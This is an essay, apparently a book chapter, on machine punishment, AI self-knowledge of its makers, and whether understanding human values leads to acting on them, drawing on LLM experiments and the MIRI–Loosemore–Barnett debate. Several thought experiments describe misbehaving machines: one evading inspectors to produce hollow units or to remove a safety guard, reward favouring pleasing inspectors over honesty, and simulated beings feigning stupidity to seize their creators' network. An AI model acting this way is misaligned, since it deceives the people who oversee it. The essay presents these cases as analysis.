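Language models punish in a way that looks more like ours. In *Outraged AI* (2025), Liu, Dai and colleagues had four models and 1,017 people play the same game. In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another. The split ranged from equal to 20 points to 10 in the divider's favour. An observer with 10 points could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time with the profile of one of the human participants.

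People punished more as the split became less fair, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished more often than people overall. Their rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split was 16 to 14 and then stayed high, and they were less sensitive to the cost. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other models but still less than people were.

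The models' choices involve more of the concept of punishment than those of the berry-eating agents. The models responded to violations of a fairness norm, penalized the player responsible, and reported negative feelings about what that player had done. But they showed less sense of proportion. A divider who kept 16 points, one more than an equal share, usually lost all of them. The game offered no milder penalty, but people more often let small offences go.

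It is also unclear what the models gave up. The human participants' points were worth money, though only a hundredth of a yuan each. The models could not spend theirs, so their weak response to cost may show only that the cost was not real for them.

Asking for ratings of emotion made both people and models punish more. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use something like emotion when they decide, and argue that it rules out an association learned from training text. That seems too strong. People who write that they are furious often go on to write about getting even, so a model that has just reported strong negative feelings might punish because it is following that pattern. The result shows that the models connect unfairness, anger and punishment, but not that they are angry.

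### Stipulated pain and hidden states

Punishment also needs something the offender would normally rather avoid. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, looked for this in nine language models. They told each model to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points, but said that choosing 3 would cause momentary pain. They varied how intense they described the pain as being and ran each version 50 times. In a second experiment, they said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure instead.

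Four of the nine models made at least one clear trade-off, switching most of their answers once the pain or pleasure passed a certain level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, kept choosing 3 for the extra point when the pain was mild but gave up the point when it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even mild pain, perhaps because they were trained to avoid harm. Some results suggest that the models misread the scale. For example, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain.

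Keeling and colleagues consider the possibility that the models represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it themselves. The models' choices fit that explanation as well as they fit real aversion. Even if the models did mind the pain, it would be a drawback of choosing 3 and not a punishment, because that choice broke no rule and followed the prompt's instructions.

The results were less consistent when the consequences could actually happen to a model. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with shutdown, deletion, human oversight, restrictions on what the model could do, and less computing power, as in the factory example. They also offered free time as a reward. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, only 5 showed a coherent pattern of preferences, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. If a machine has no stable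 preference about its computing power, reducing that power is a poor way to punish it.

In these experiments the researchers only described the consequences, but Berg and Kaiser directly changed the internal activity of seven openly available models. They found a direction in that activity for *valence*, which is how good or bad a state is, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had found directions for emotions. Each model then processed descriptions of two zones with meaningless names, and the researchers pushed its activity along the valence direction while it processed the passages about one zone. They stopped pushing before asking the model which zone it would rather continue in.

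Five of the seven models robustly leaned towards a zone after a positive push and away from it after a negative one, even when the text they had processed was identical. One model, OLMo-2-32B, also had a tool that could cancel the push. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under a strong negative push, 21 per cent under a weaker one, and 4 to 5 per cent under a positive one. It used the tool on about 7 per cent of turns when the push was in a random direction.

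This is better evidence of aversion than the game with stipulated pain, because the models were not responding to a description of something unpleasant. Berg and Kaiser stress that it does not show the models experienced anything. The experiment also lacks every other element of punishment, since the models had done nothing to cause the negative state.

A further test left it unclear whether the zone had become bad for the model in particular. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, pushing the model's activity during her visits changed the model's choice about as much as pushing it during the model's own visits. The models also predicted that someone who had never been to either zone would share the preference. The push seems to have made the zone bad for everyone, whereas a punishment is meant to be bad for the offender in particular. A machine that learned about punishment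 in this way might conclude that the manager's office is a bad place, without realising that this depends on what a person has done.

### Whether a machine could be punished

The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that the weapon could not be, because we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and we can punish it only if it can suffer. Dismantling a weapon that cannot suffer might make the world safer, but it would not be a punishment.

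Hart's definition is slightly less demanding, because it requires only something *normally* considered unpleasant. Sending a man to prison punishes him even if he turns out to like it there. Sparrow could reply that prison can at least be bad for a man, while nothing is bad for a weapon. If so, whether we could punish a machine depends on whether it has anything to lose, and Boden's claim that computers have no needs would suggest that it doesn't. But Hart also warned against using a definition to end an argument about punishment. Even if cutting a machine's computing power is not punishment, we can still ask whether there is any point in doing it.

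Someone who believes in deterrence can say that punishing a robot sometimes makes sense. A commenter on the blog Conscious Entities argues that we punish people because they do not want to be punished, which gives them a reason to behave. The same reasoning applies to a robot with desires that we can frustrate, whether or not it suffers. Another commenter thinks that people rely on punishment because they cannot rewire one another's brains, and that it would be better to fix a robot's software than to punish it.

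That is sensible advice when engineers know what to fix. With a large neural network they often don't, which might make threats seem attractive. But a machine that only calculates expected penalties has a reason to avoid being caught. In the safety guard example, a machine that could halve the inspector's chance of noticing would cut the expected fine from 50 units to 25, making it profitable again to remove the guard. A machine that understood why the guard was there and cared about the workers' fingers would not need the threat to leave it in place.

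Copying also makes it unclear which machine, if any, to punish. The blog Conscious Entities imagines a robot, Crimbot 1, that commits a crime. Engineers then copy its program into a new body and wipe the old one. Punishing the old body seems pointless because it now runs an innocent program, but the program in the new body is only a copy, and the engineers could make a hundred more. The blog also imagines one robot that saves and reloads its program every second, and another that merely pauses for the same length of time. They behave identically, so it is hard to believe that only the second can be guilty of anything.

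The blog concludes that such robots lack the personal identity that moral responsibility requires. Several commenters reply that duplicating people would create the same puzzles, so the problem may lie in our practices, which developed for beings that aren't copied. The problem is most serious when punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve. If a hundred copies all remember the crime, punishing one lets the other ninety-nine off, while punishing them all multiplies the penalty for a single act. Whether punishment works as a deterrent depends on what the robot cares about. The commenter who defends deterrence says that threatening a robot's copies makes sense if it cares what happens to them, and that punishing it after a shutdown is pointless if it doesn't care what happens after that.

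If punishment expresses condemnation, it may also be meant for people other than the offender. Feinberg thought that punishment allows a state to disavow what someone has done. A company that publicly withdraws a machine after a fatal accident might similarly disavow what the machine did, for the sake of the victim's family, even if the machine understands nothing. But expressing condemnation is not enough for punishment. According to Herodotus, the Persian king Xerxes had the sea whipped after a storm destroyed his bridges, which showed everyone his anger but did not punish the sea.

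To be the audience for punishment, a machine would have to understand what people blamed it for and recognise the act as its own. A copy that had been running for only an hour could read the record of an accident, work out which rule the machine involved had broken and explain why the family affected was angry, but it might still not know whether it was that machine.

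## Whether a machine could know that it was made, and by whom

The factory machine could read a full history of the company that built it, including the day engineers first switched it on, and think the history was about some other machine. More detail about the engineers would not correct the mistake, because the machine would still not know that the history was about itself.

To know its own origins, a machine would have to know at least four things: that someone makes things of its kind, that it is one of those things, who made it, and what they made it for. It could know some of these without the others. A child left at a hospital door knows that some woman gave birth to her, but may never learn who. Archaeologists know that people in the Roman Empire made small hollow bronze objects with twelve faces, but not what they made them for.

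### Knowing which thing one is

The philosopher John Perry begins *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) by describing how he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own trolley only when he formed a new belief, which he would express by saying "I am making a mess". Perry argued that no description can replace the word "I" here. Even the belief that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

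In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis argued that someone can fail to know who he is without missing any ordinary fact about the world. He imagined two gods who know every such fact. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thought that neither need know which of the two he is. He concluded that to have a belief about oneself is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the coldest mountain, and that a complete description of the world can leave this out. A god could learn which one he is by looking at what he throws, but he still could not learn it from the complete description.

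So the machine cannot derive the second piece of knowledge from the first, even with the third and fourth added. Its files might record that a certain company built unit 7 in March to maximize output, but to conclude that this company built *it*, the machine must connect that description to its own situation. If the machine reads in its manual that only unit 7 controls the third line, it can send a command to slow down and watch which line responds. A machine that can act and see the results can therefore identify itself fairly easily, while one that only reads would need someone to address it directly. If engineers announce that they will switch off unit 7 on Friday, the machine has a reason to prepare only if it knows that it is unit 7.

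### Working it out from sparse data

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), people considerably cleverer than us work out who runs their world without being told. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 signals, about a month and a half later. The signals form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. One leading theory is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and another is that it encodes a kind of computer program. Ten years later a second grid arrives, which fits small movements of the objects but not the program.

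The people derive the laws of this other physics from further grids. Millennia later, they realise that some of the objects are creatures waving tentacles, which are trying to teach them the word "rock". The people infer that the creatures are not very bright and probably evolved asexually, and that the people's own universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer. They then pretend to be stupid, talk their way into the creatures' network and take control. This takes half a billion years for the people, but only about three days for the creatures.

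Yudkowsky accepts two limits on what anyone can learn from data. Each bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with something provides no information about it. The first limit still allows a great deal to be learned, since 22 perfectly informative bits would pick out one possibility among 4,194,304, and the people in the story receive 4,194,304 bits.

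The second limit, a lack of distinguishing evidence, is more serious for a machine wondering about its makers. Suppose the machine starts with odds of 1 to 100 that someone built it, then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely if someone did. Each observation doubles the odds, so they end at about 10 to 1 in favour. Now suppose it wonders whether its owners built it for profit or to supply a charity at cost, and that they would have given it the same cameras, orders and rewards either way. Every observation is equally likely on both hypotheses, so the odds never move. Intelligence helps the machine notice evidence that distinguishes the two, but only if such evidence reaches it.

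Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The blogger titotal investigated this claim, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Three frames would not show that gravity weakens with distance, and two apples falling side by side do not visibly attract each other. To explain their fall by attraction, the observer has to imagine a planet far outside the picture. A defender can reply that a clever mind would think of unseen planets, and that Yudkowsky only said the theory would be under consideration. This is fair, but it makes the claim much weaker. A machine might likewise consider the hypothesis that it was made by someone, long before it had any good reason to believe so.

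The people in the story also have the advantage of knowing about computers, evolution and messages before the stars flicker, so they already have the concept of a maker. The creatures are trying to communicate, and they send pictures of themselves. Even so, the people never learn why anyone created their universe. An agent that learned from reward alone in a world of berries would have neither the concepts nor the pictures.

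The factory machine has the advantage of more data, since a single uncompressed frame from an ordinary webcam contains more than the whole first grid. It might watch engineers install another unit like itself, and notice that its own behaviour changes after they type. If it had some idea of what it is to do something on purpose, it could infer fairly safely that people had made it too. Learning their purpose would be harder, since it would have to distinguish what they wanted from what they happened to reward.

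### Beings who have only the idea of a maker

In *Vacío Perfecto* (*A Perfect Vacuum* in English), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1971) reviewed books that do not exist. "Non Serviam" is his review of a book by a Professor Dobb, who has created a world of conscious beings inside a computer. Dobb watches them but never reveals himself, so they have much less evidence than Yudkowsky's people. They argue about whether anyone made them and, if so, whether they ought to love and serve him. Damon points out in *The Refusal* that they also argue about what such a maker would owe them.

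One of the beings reasons that an all-powerful maker could have made his existence certain. Since the maker evidently did not think this necessary, it would be unjust of him to punish those who fail to believe in him. The being concludes that he and his companions serve only themselves. Dobb, who made their world, agrees. He could add an afterlife to it and reward the believers, but he would be ashamed to. He also knows that their world will end when his university refuses to pay for the electricity that runs it.

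The argument is about what the beings ought to do, and it holds whether or not Dobb exists. They understand what having a maker would mean, and can work out what would follow, without knowing that they have one. But like Yudkowsky's people, they are characters whose author gave them human concepts, so the story can't show that a machine would think of the question on its own.

A language model trained on text from before computers existed comes closer to a machine that nobody has told about its origins. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one whose text stops at 1913. Books of that period discuss births, clocks and mechanical dolls, but not language models. If someone asked such a model how it came to exist, it would probably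 describe a human birth, because nearly every "I" in its training text referred to a person.

But the makers of these models also leave traces in them. Talkie contains information about the United Nations because some later text got through the filters. An earlier version began answering in lists like those on modern websites after it was trained with a current AI model judging its answers. Luo and colleagues mention another group's model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that writes "Digitized by Google". A careful reasoner could conclude from these traces that someone had assembled its training texts long after they were written, but a model that only repeats the phrase has not drawn that conclusion.

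### What models know because someone told them

Developers normally tell a model what it is. This is a legitimate way to learn one's origins, since most people know who their parents are and when they were born only because others told them. But people also use what they are told. Someone who hears that a disease runs in her mother's family, for example, may see a doctor.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could use such facts. They trained models on documents describing fictional chatbots, including one that always replies in German. They then had the model play that chatbot, without mentioning German or giving any examples. Models could sometimes act on the description, but only if training had included many rewordings of it. Larger models did better. This early result showed that a fact in a training document can later guide what a model does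 in a role, though the researchers still had to tell the model which chatbot it was.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, published by Laine and colleagues in 2024, contains more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some are about language models in general, while others require a model to recognise its own text or follow an instruction that depends on which model it is. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Both studies are now outdated as measures of ability, but they introduced a useful distinction between knowing facts about models and acting on them as facts about oneself.

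Newer models can still be wrong about who made them. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity inside riddles, role-play and pictures, and put them to 16 models in 90 or 120 conversations each. If a model avoided the question, another model pressed it up to three more times. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82 per cent. The false claims most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rate fell from 74 to 14 per cent between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model.

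The prompts were designed to cause mistakes, so these rates don't show how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. Krishna and Jain used a third model to judge the answers, and found that it sometimes confused direct claims with hinted ones. They suspect that some models learned the wrong name by training on the output of others, but say their evidence is only correlational. In any case, an Alibaba model that says Google made it is repeating something from its training text, and one that correctly names Alibaba may be doing the same.

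### Recognising one's own words and states

Dorobantu cites McCarthy's suggestion that an artificial mind could have full access to its own internal states, and speculates that a strong AI might know itself completely. A machine could not learn who made it from a complete list of its states, just as a person could not learn who her grandparents were from a brain scan. But by noticing its own states, it could learn about itself without being told.

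In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began with the simpler question of whether a model can tell its own messages from other people's. They placed the same short text in a conversation as the model's message, the user's or the system's, and compared the model's internal activity. In 13 of 25 models, the activity differed when the message was the model's own. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as theirs when asked, and no model without this difference in activity could do so. One Qwen model answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

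The researchers then edited the mark. When they gave the model's own message the mark of a user's message, the model stopped claiming it. They also ran a guessing game in which the writer of a message announced that they had chosen a secret number, and the model had to work out whether it should guess. Changing the mark changed the model's role. This is close to Perry in the supermarket, because the model's next action depends on whether "the writer of this message" is itself.

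But the text could have been written by someone else, so a model that answered "you" was right about the role the conversation gave it but could be wrong about who had written the words. In the Qwen model, recognition also relied heavily on formatting. When the researchers removed an empty block that normally precedes the model's messages, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, although the model still recognised 63 per cent of its messages if it could reason first.

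Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual type of language-model network, only because it was trained to. A report counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. To test this, Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept, such as "dust", to a Claude model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released Claude models made no false reports, though some unreleased versions did.

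In another experiment, on authorship, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and the model's later output described the word as an accident. If he had also injected the activity pattern for bread beforehand, the output tended to describe the word as intended. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activity, which is a better basis for "I wrote that" than a label in the conversation.

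Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the first experiment shows awareness of internal states. They suggest that a model may only notice that something is odd. They repeated the experiment with openly available models and added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed to detect injections also reported injections in these trials. When given a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, neither could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's own models, so the same explanation may not apply to Claude. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from different tests that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies. The evidence supports some self-monitoring in some models, but this self-monitoring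 is patchy and far from McCarthy's full access.

A machine might even learn something about its purpose through introspection, since training leaves it with tendencies that it could notice. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that its code was insecure. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studied when such reports become accurate. The researchers trained a model to choose for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa minds a noisy washing machine, but never trained it to describe those preferences. Partway through training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

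So a model can do what its trainers want long before it can describe what that is. The reports in this study were about characters. Smaller models trained the same way did not learn to report accurately, although one did markedly better when the researchers trained only its early layers. Even an accurate report would show a machine only what it had come to do, which may differ from what its makers hoped for.

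### From knowing the makers to sharing their aims

Suppose the factory machine learns all four things, and so knows that a company built it and wanted it to produce as many units as possible. It does not follow that the machine should want this too, or care about the people at the company. Being made to produce units gives it a reason to produce them only if it already cares about fulfilling its makers' purpose, or about something else that producing units would serve.

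The usual comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more surviving descendants, which is why people enjoy sex. Many people understand this and still use contraception, because knowing why they have a desire doesn't make them want as many descendants as possible. Similarly, a machine could learn that its developers rewarded it for output and still pursue whatever goal the rewards had actually produced.

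Evolution is not a person, however, so people who use contraception aren't disregarding anyone's wishes. A child whose parents had her to take over the farm is a better comparison in this respect. She knows exactly what they wanted, and she may love them, but she can still become a dentist. Developers might also succeed in training a language model to want what they want, because it learns from text what people want before they reward it for anything. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness while selection was shaping their desires. The comparison with evolution therefore shows that a machine could know its maker's purpose without sharing it, but it doesn't show that this is likely. Hinton's maternal machine would care about people because of how they had trained it, even if it never learned who its makers were.

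Language models show something like loyalty to their makers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used word-association tests and found that models tended to link positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. But when the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to the identity it had been given. This suggests that what a model believes about its origins can affect whom it favours. It is weak evidence that models care, though, because a model whose preference shifts so easily is probably continuing a pattern in which speakers praise their own side.

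### Whether a machine would owe its makers anything

Someone could reply that a machine *ought* to care about its makers, whether or not it does. Aristotle thought that children can never fully repay their parents, who gave them existence, food and education. John Locke went further, arguing that people are God's property because God made them, and that they are here to do his business. If making something were enough to own it, the machine's makers could also claim its service.

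Locke refused to extend the argument to parents. He thought they do not really make their children, because they have no idea how to put together a living body. The developers of a neural network are in a similar position. They choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write the finished network and often cannot explain how it works. This makes it hard to base a machine's duties on workmanship, although a court might still treat the machine as the company's property.

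Gratitude is a more promising basis, because it depends on how the makers treated the machine. Fred Berger argued in *Gratitude* (1975) that we owe gratitude for benevolence, not simply for benefits. If a stranger finds a man's lost wallet and spends the money on a week of good meals, she owes him no thanks. But developers might give up an easier profit to build a machine whose life goes well. They might teach it patiently, ask what it prefers, and keep it running when it would be cheaper to replace it. If the machine understood all this and felt no goodwill towards them, it would seem to fail in the same way as an ungrateful child.

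This case assumes that things can go well or badly for the machine. If Boden is right that computers have no needs, perhaps nobody can do one a favour. Even if something can be good for the machine, it is disputed whether being created benefits it, because nobody would have missed out if it had never been made. Gratitude for later care avoids this difficulty, and the machine would owe it equally to a carer who had no part in making it.

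The case also assumes that the makers acted partly for the machine's sake, but the factory's owners wanted units. Mixed motives don't rule out gratitude, since patients are rightly grateful to nurses who are also paid, but the owners would need to have cared about the machine as more than equipment.

Being someone's maker may create more duties for the maker. Immanuel Kant argued that because parents bring a person into the world without her consent, they must try to make her content with her condition. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that people who create AI systems with human-like minds would likewise owe them more than they owe strangers, because the creators are responsible for the systems' existence and nature. On this view, Dobb owes his beings a good deal before they owe him anything.

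Even where gratitude is due, it doesn't require sharing the makers' goals. The farmer's daughter should visit her parents and help them when they are ill, but she doesn't have to want a larger harvest. A grateful factory machine would have a reason to wish its makers well, and that might be a reason to refuse an order that would ruin them.

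## From understanding human values to acting on them

The factory's owners may not mind whether the machine is grateful, as long as it does what they mean. When they asked for as many units as possible, they obviously didn't mean that it should lock the workers in, and a machine that understood people would know this. Some writers have concluded that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant by their instructions and therefore follow them as intended.

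### The argument from understanding to obedience

In a well-known story, people tell a superintelligent machine to make them happy, and it puts them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, whether they like it or not. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) argues that this story contradicts itself. The machine is supposedly too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that kindness to people could mean violently forcing something on them. If a person proposed this, we would doubt their sanity. To outwit everyone who tried to switch it off, the machine would have to understand many things as subtle as happiness, so it would be odd for it to misunderstand happiness so badly.

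Loosemore's second point is that a capable machine would know it can reach wrong conclusions, because its concepts have blurred edges, its information may be out of date, and it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. Suppose its programmers tell it that the drip is such a mistake. The story works only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks that no coherent mind could know it was fallible and still treat this one conclusion as beyond doubt. He expects that a capable machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

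He also thinks the danger is limited to machines that pursue a goal written as an explicit formula. In the alternative he favours, many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and no single formula controls what the system does. He noted that there were no working general intelligences of the first kind, while the roughly seven billion people alive were all examples of the second. Language models are closer to the second kind, so if he is right, they should be fairly safe from gross misreadings.

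According to a reply in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a machine can doubt its beliefs without doubting its goal. A belief can be mistaken because it is supposed to match something. Suppose the machine's goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a certain sample as closely as possible. If people protest, the machine can accept that they hate the result, but their protests don't show that their brain chemistry has stopped resembling the sample. The protests would be evidence of a mistake only if the machine's goal were already to do what people meant.

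### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made the same distinction in his essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). He imagines a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. The man wonders whether the machine was too stupid to understand him, too weak to help or cruel enough to enjoy his suffering, but none of these seems likely. Bensinger points out that the man has overlooked another possibility, that the machine may not care. Its model of the world can include everything he values, in more detail than he could give, while its goal refers to something else.

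Loosemore's complaint was about incoherence. He protested that he had never claimed a machine too stupid to understand an order to be friendly would be too stupid to be dangerous. But Bensinger's distinction also answers the complaint about incoherence, because a machine that knows what people meant and pursues something else has no false beliefs and makes no mistakes in its reasoning.

The factory shows how this could happen. Suppose the machine's goal is the number of units that pass the counter at the gate in a week. It can make 1,000 sound units, or 1,500 hollow ones that the counter can't tell from the real thing. It understands perfectly well that the owners want units they can sell. If they discover the hollow units, they will stop the line at 600. Writing *d* for the chance of discovery, the expected count from making hollow units is

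1,500 × (1 − d) + 600 × d = 1,500 − 900d

This is greater than 1,000 whenever *d* is below about 0.56. If the chance of discovery is 0.8, the expected count is 780, so the machine makes sound units. If it learns enough about the owners to lower the chance to 0.3, perhaps by finding out which reports they never read, the expected count rises to 1,230, so the machine makes hollow units. The machine understands everyone correctly throughout, and understanding the owners better makes it *less* obedient because it uses what it knows about them to avoid being caught.

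Understanding what people meant leads to obedience only if the machine chooses its actions at least partly because they are what people meant, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that. Even if moral internalism is true, the machine can predict the owners' anger without judging the hollow units wrong itself, because it only has to know that the owners would.

Loosemore suggests a way to supply the premise. Programmers could add code that compares the machine's plans with their stated intentions and asks them when in doubt. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why it would do this *before* asking them, if it was supposed to ask first. This is a good question if the machine's goal really is to ask first, in the ordinary sense of asking, because asking would then be as much its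 goal as anything else and it would not look for a way around it. But the programmers of such a machine would already have given it a goal that matches their intentions, which Bensinger says is the hard part.

Bensinger also argued that the order of events makes the problem harder. Programmers have to give the first version of a machine its goal while it is still too simple to understand human values, and they can't write those values down precisely. By the time the machine can understand what they wanted, it already has a goal and no reason to exchange it for theirs. The programmers could tell the early version to adopt their values once it understood them, but they would have to put that instruction in terms it could already follow, and a small error might be disastrous. A later, wiser machine could tell them how to write the instruction properly, but they would need that advice before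 they built the machine.

### What language models changed

Language models don't follow this order, because they learn a lot about what people value in pretraining, long before they could overpower anyone. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that researchers at MIRI should therefore consider the problem easier than they once did.

Barnett's argument depends on separating understanding human values from *specifying* them. A machine that understands them may keep quiet or lie. A specification is a function people can use to get a judgment of how good an outcome is from a description of it. Barnett points out that anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and get a judgment approaching the quality of an ordinary person's. He expected later models to do this more reliably. GPT-4 also generally did what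 its users meant, even when their words allowed something else. Barnett claims that the function people would want a machine to pursue, once thought very hard to write, now more or less exists. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

One commenter on Barnett's post objects that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short specification of human values, and nobody thinks it makes AI safe. Others reply that the comparison is unfair because a stranger is slow, knows nothing about the situation and is less clever than the machine, whereas a language model can be part of the machine and draw on everything the machine knows. This is a real advantage, since the factory machine could check every plan with a language model before acting, which it could hardly do with a stranger.

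Still, a language model's judgments may be good enough for giving advice but not for a machine to maximize. Suppose the model wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000, which would be an excellent record for a human adviser. If a machine searches a million bad plans for the one the model scores highest, it will find about a hundred that the model wrongly approves, and the one it picks may well be among them. Another commenter accepts that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but says the difficulty was always to make powerful systems care robustly, including when they search much harder for ways to succeed.

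### What the critics said before and what they say now

Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, who is also at MIRI, replied to Barnett that they had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. Much of the argument has been about whether this accurately describes their earlier views.

People most often cite Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) against them. It describes a hypothetical device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He also cares about her health, her state of mind, and any harm her rescue does to other people, and the wish would need a clause for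 each. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality".

Many readers took this to mean that machines would be unable to grasp common sense, which language models then seemed to refute. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note calling this reading a misrepresentation. The Outcome Pump isn't an AI and understands nothing, and he says the essay is about how much information has to get into a machine's *goals*. The text supports him, since nothing in the story depends on the device making a wrong prediction. In a longer reply, Yudkowsky puts the amount at perhaps tens of thousands of bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. He adds that the essay doesn't say these bits would be hard to put in, only that someone would have to do it. He says that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about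 the mother, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

Other passages Barnett collected are harder to reconcile with the claim that getting an AI to care about human values was the only serious difficulty. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task. In a 2017 talk he discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. In its technical agenda from the same year, MIRI called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form. But MIRI also said that a machine able to work out the intended goals would not be enough, because something must also make it pursue them, and supported this with the familiar comparison between evolution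 and contraception. So MIRI treated specifying the goal and getting a machine to pursue it as separate problems, and thought both were hard.

In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of another writer's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language skills so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. He denies that it should make anyone much more hopeful, and has asked critics for concrete ways a machine's skill with language would help people control a superintelligence. One suggestion was to make systems reason in ordinary language so that people can read their reasoning. Soares now says that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any intended goal at all, rather than choosing the goal.

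The historical record therefore supports Barnett on specification and Yudkowsky on understanding. Neither result settles how dangerous machines will be. Barnett says that what MIRI argues now matters much more than whether its old arguments were mistaken.

The early arrival of understanding does, however, remove one obstacle from Bensinger's account. One reply to Yudkowsky explains that a machine seemed to need understanding before it could care, and dangerous abilities before it could understand. If understanding comes before dangerous abilities, developers can try to train a machine to act on it while they can still correct the machine. The same reply warns that good behaviour in training could come from real caring, deception or some kind of detached compliance. Other replies stress that language models already follow instructions as people intend them, as well as understanding them, which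 is evidence that training can connect what a model knows with what it does. How far this holds in stronger models depends on what training has connected to their choices.

### Whether training would use the concept of honesty

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that concepts a machine has early are more likely to shape its motives. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had to shape their motives around things they could already recognise, such as sweet food and attractive partners. A language model, however, has the concept of honesty before anyone rewards it for honest answers. Training can then make the model more likely to choose whatever it recognises as honest, without building a motive out of cruder parts.

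Adding emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed which activities it preferred, which is some evidence that concepts from pretraining can affect choices in this way. But the model also has many other concepts that training could use. Suppose the factory machine writes 100 reports on faulty units and earns a point for each one the inspectors accept, but the inspectors reject two true reports. A machine that always tells the truth earns 98 points, and one that writes whatever the inspectors will accept earns 100. The reward slightly favours the second machine, even though both understand honesty equally well. If the inspectors never made mistakes, both machines would earn 100 and the reward would favour neither.

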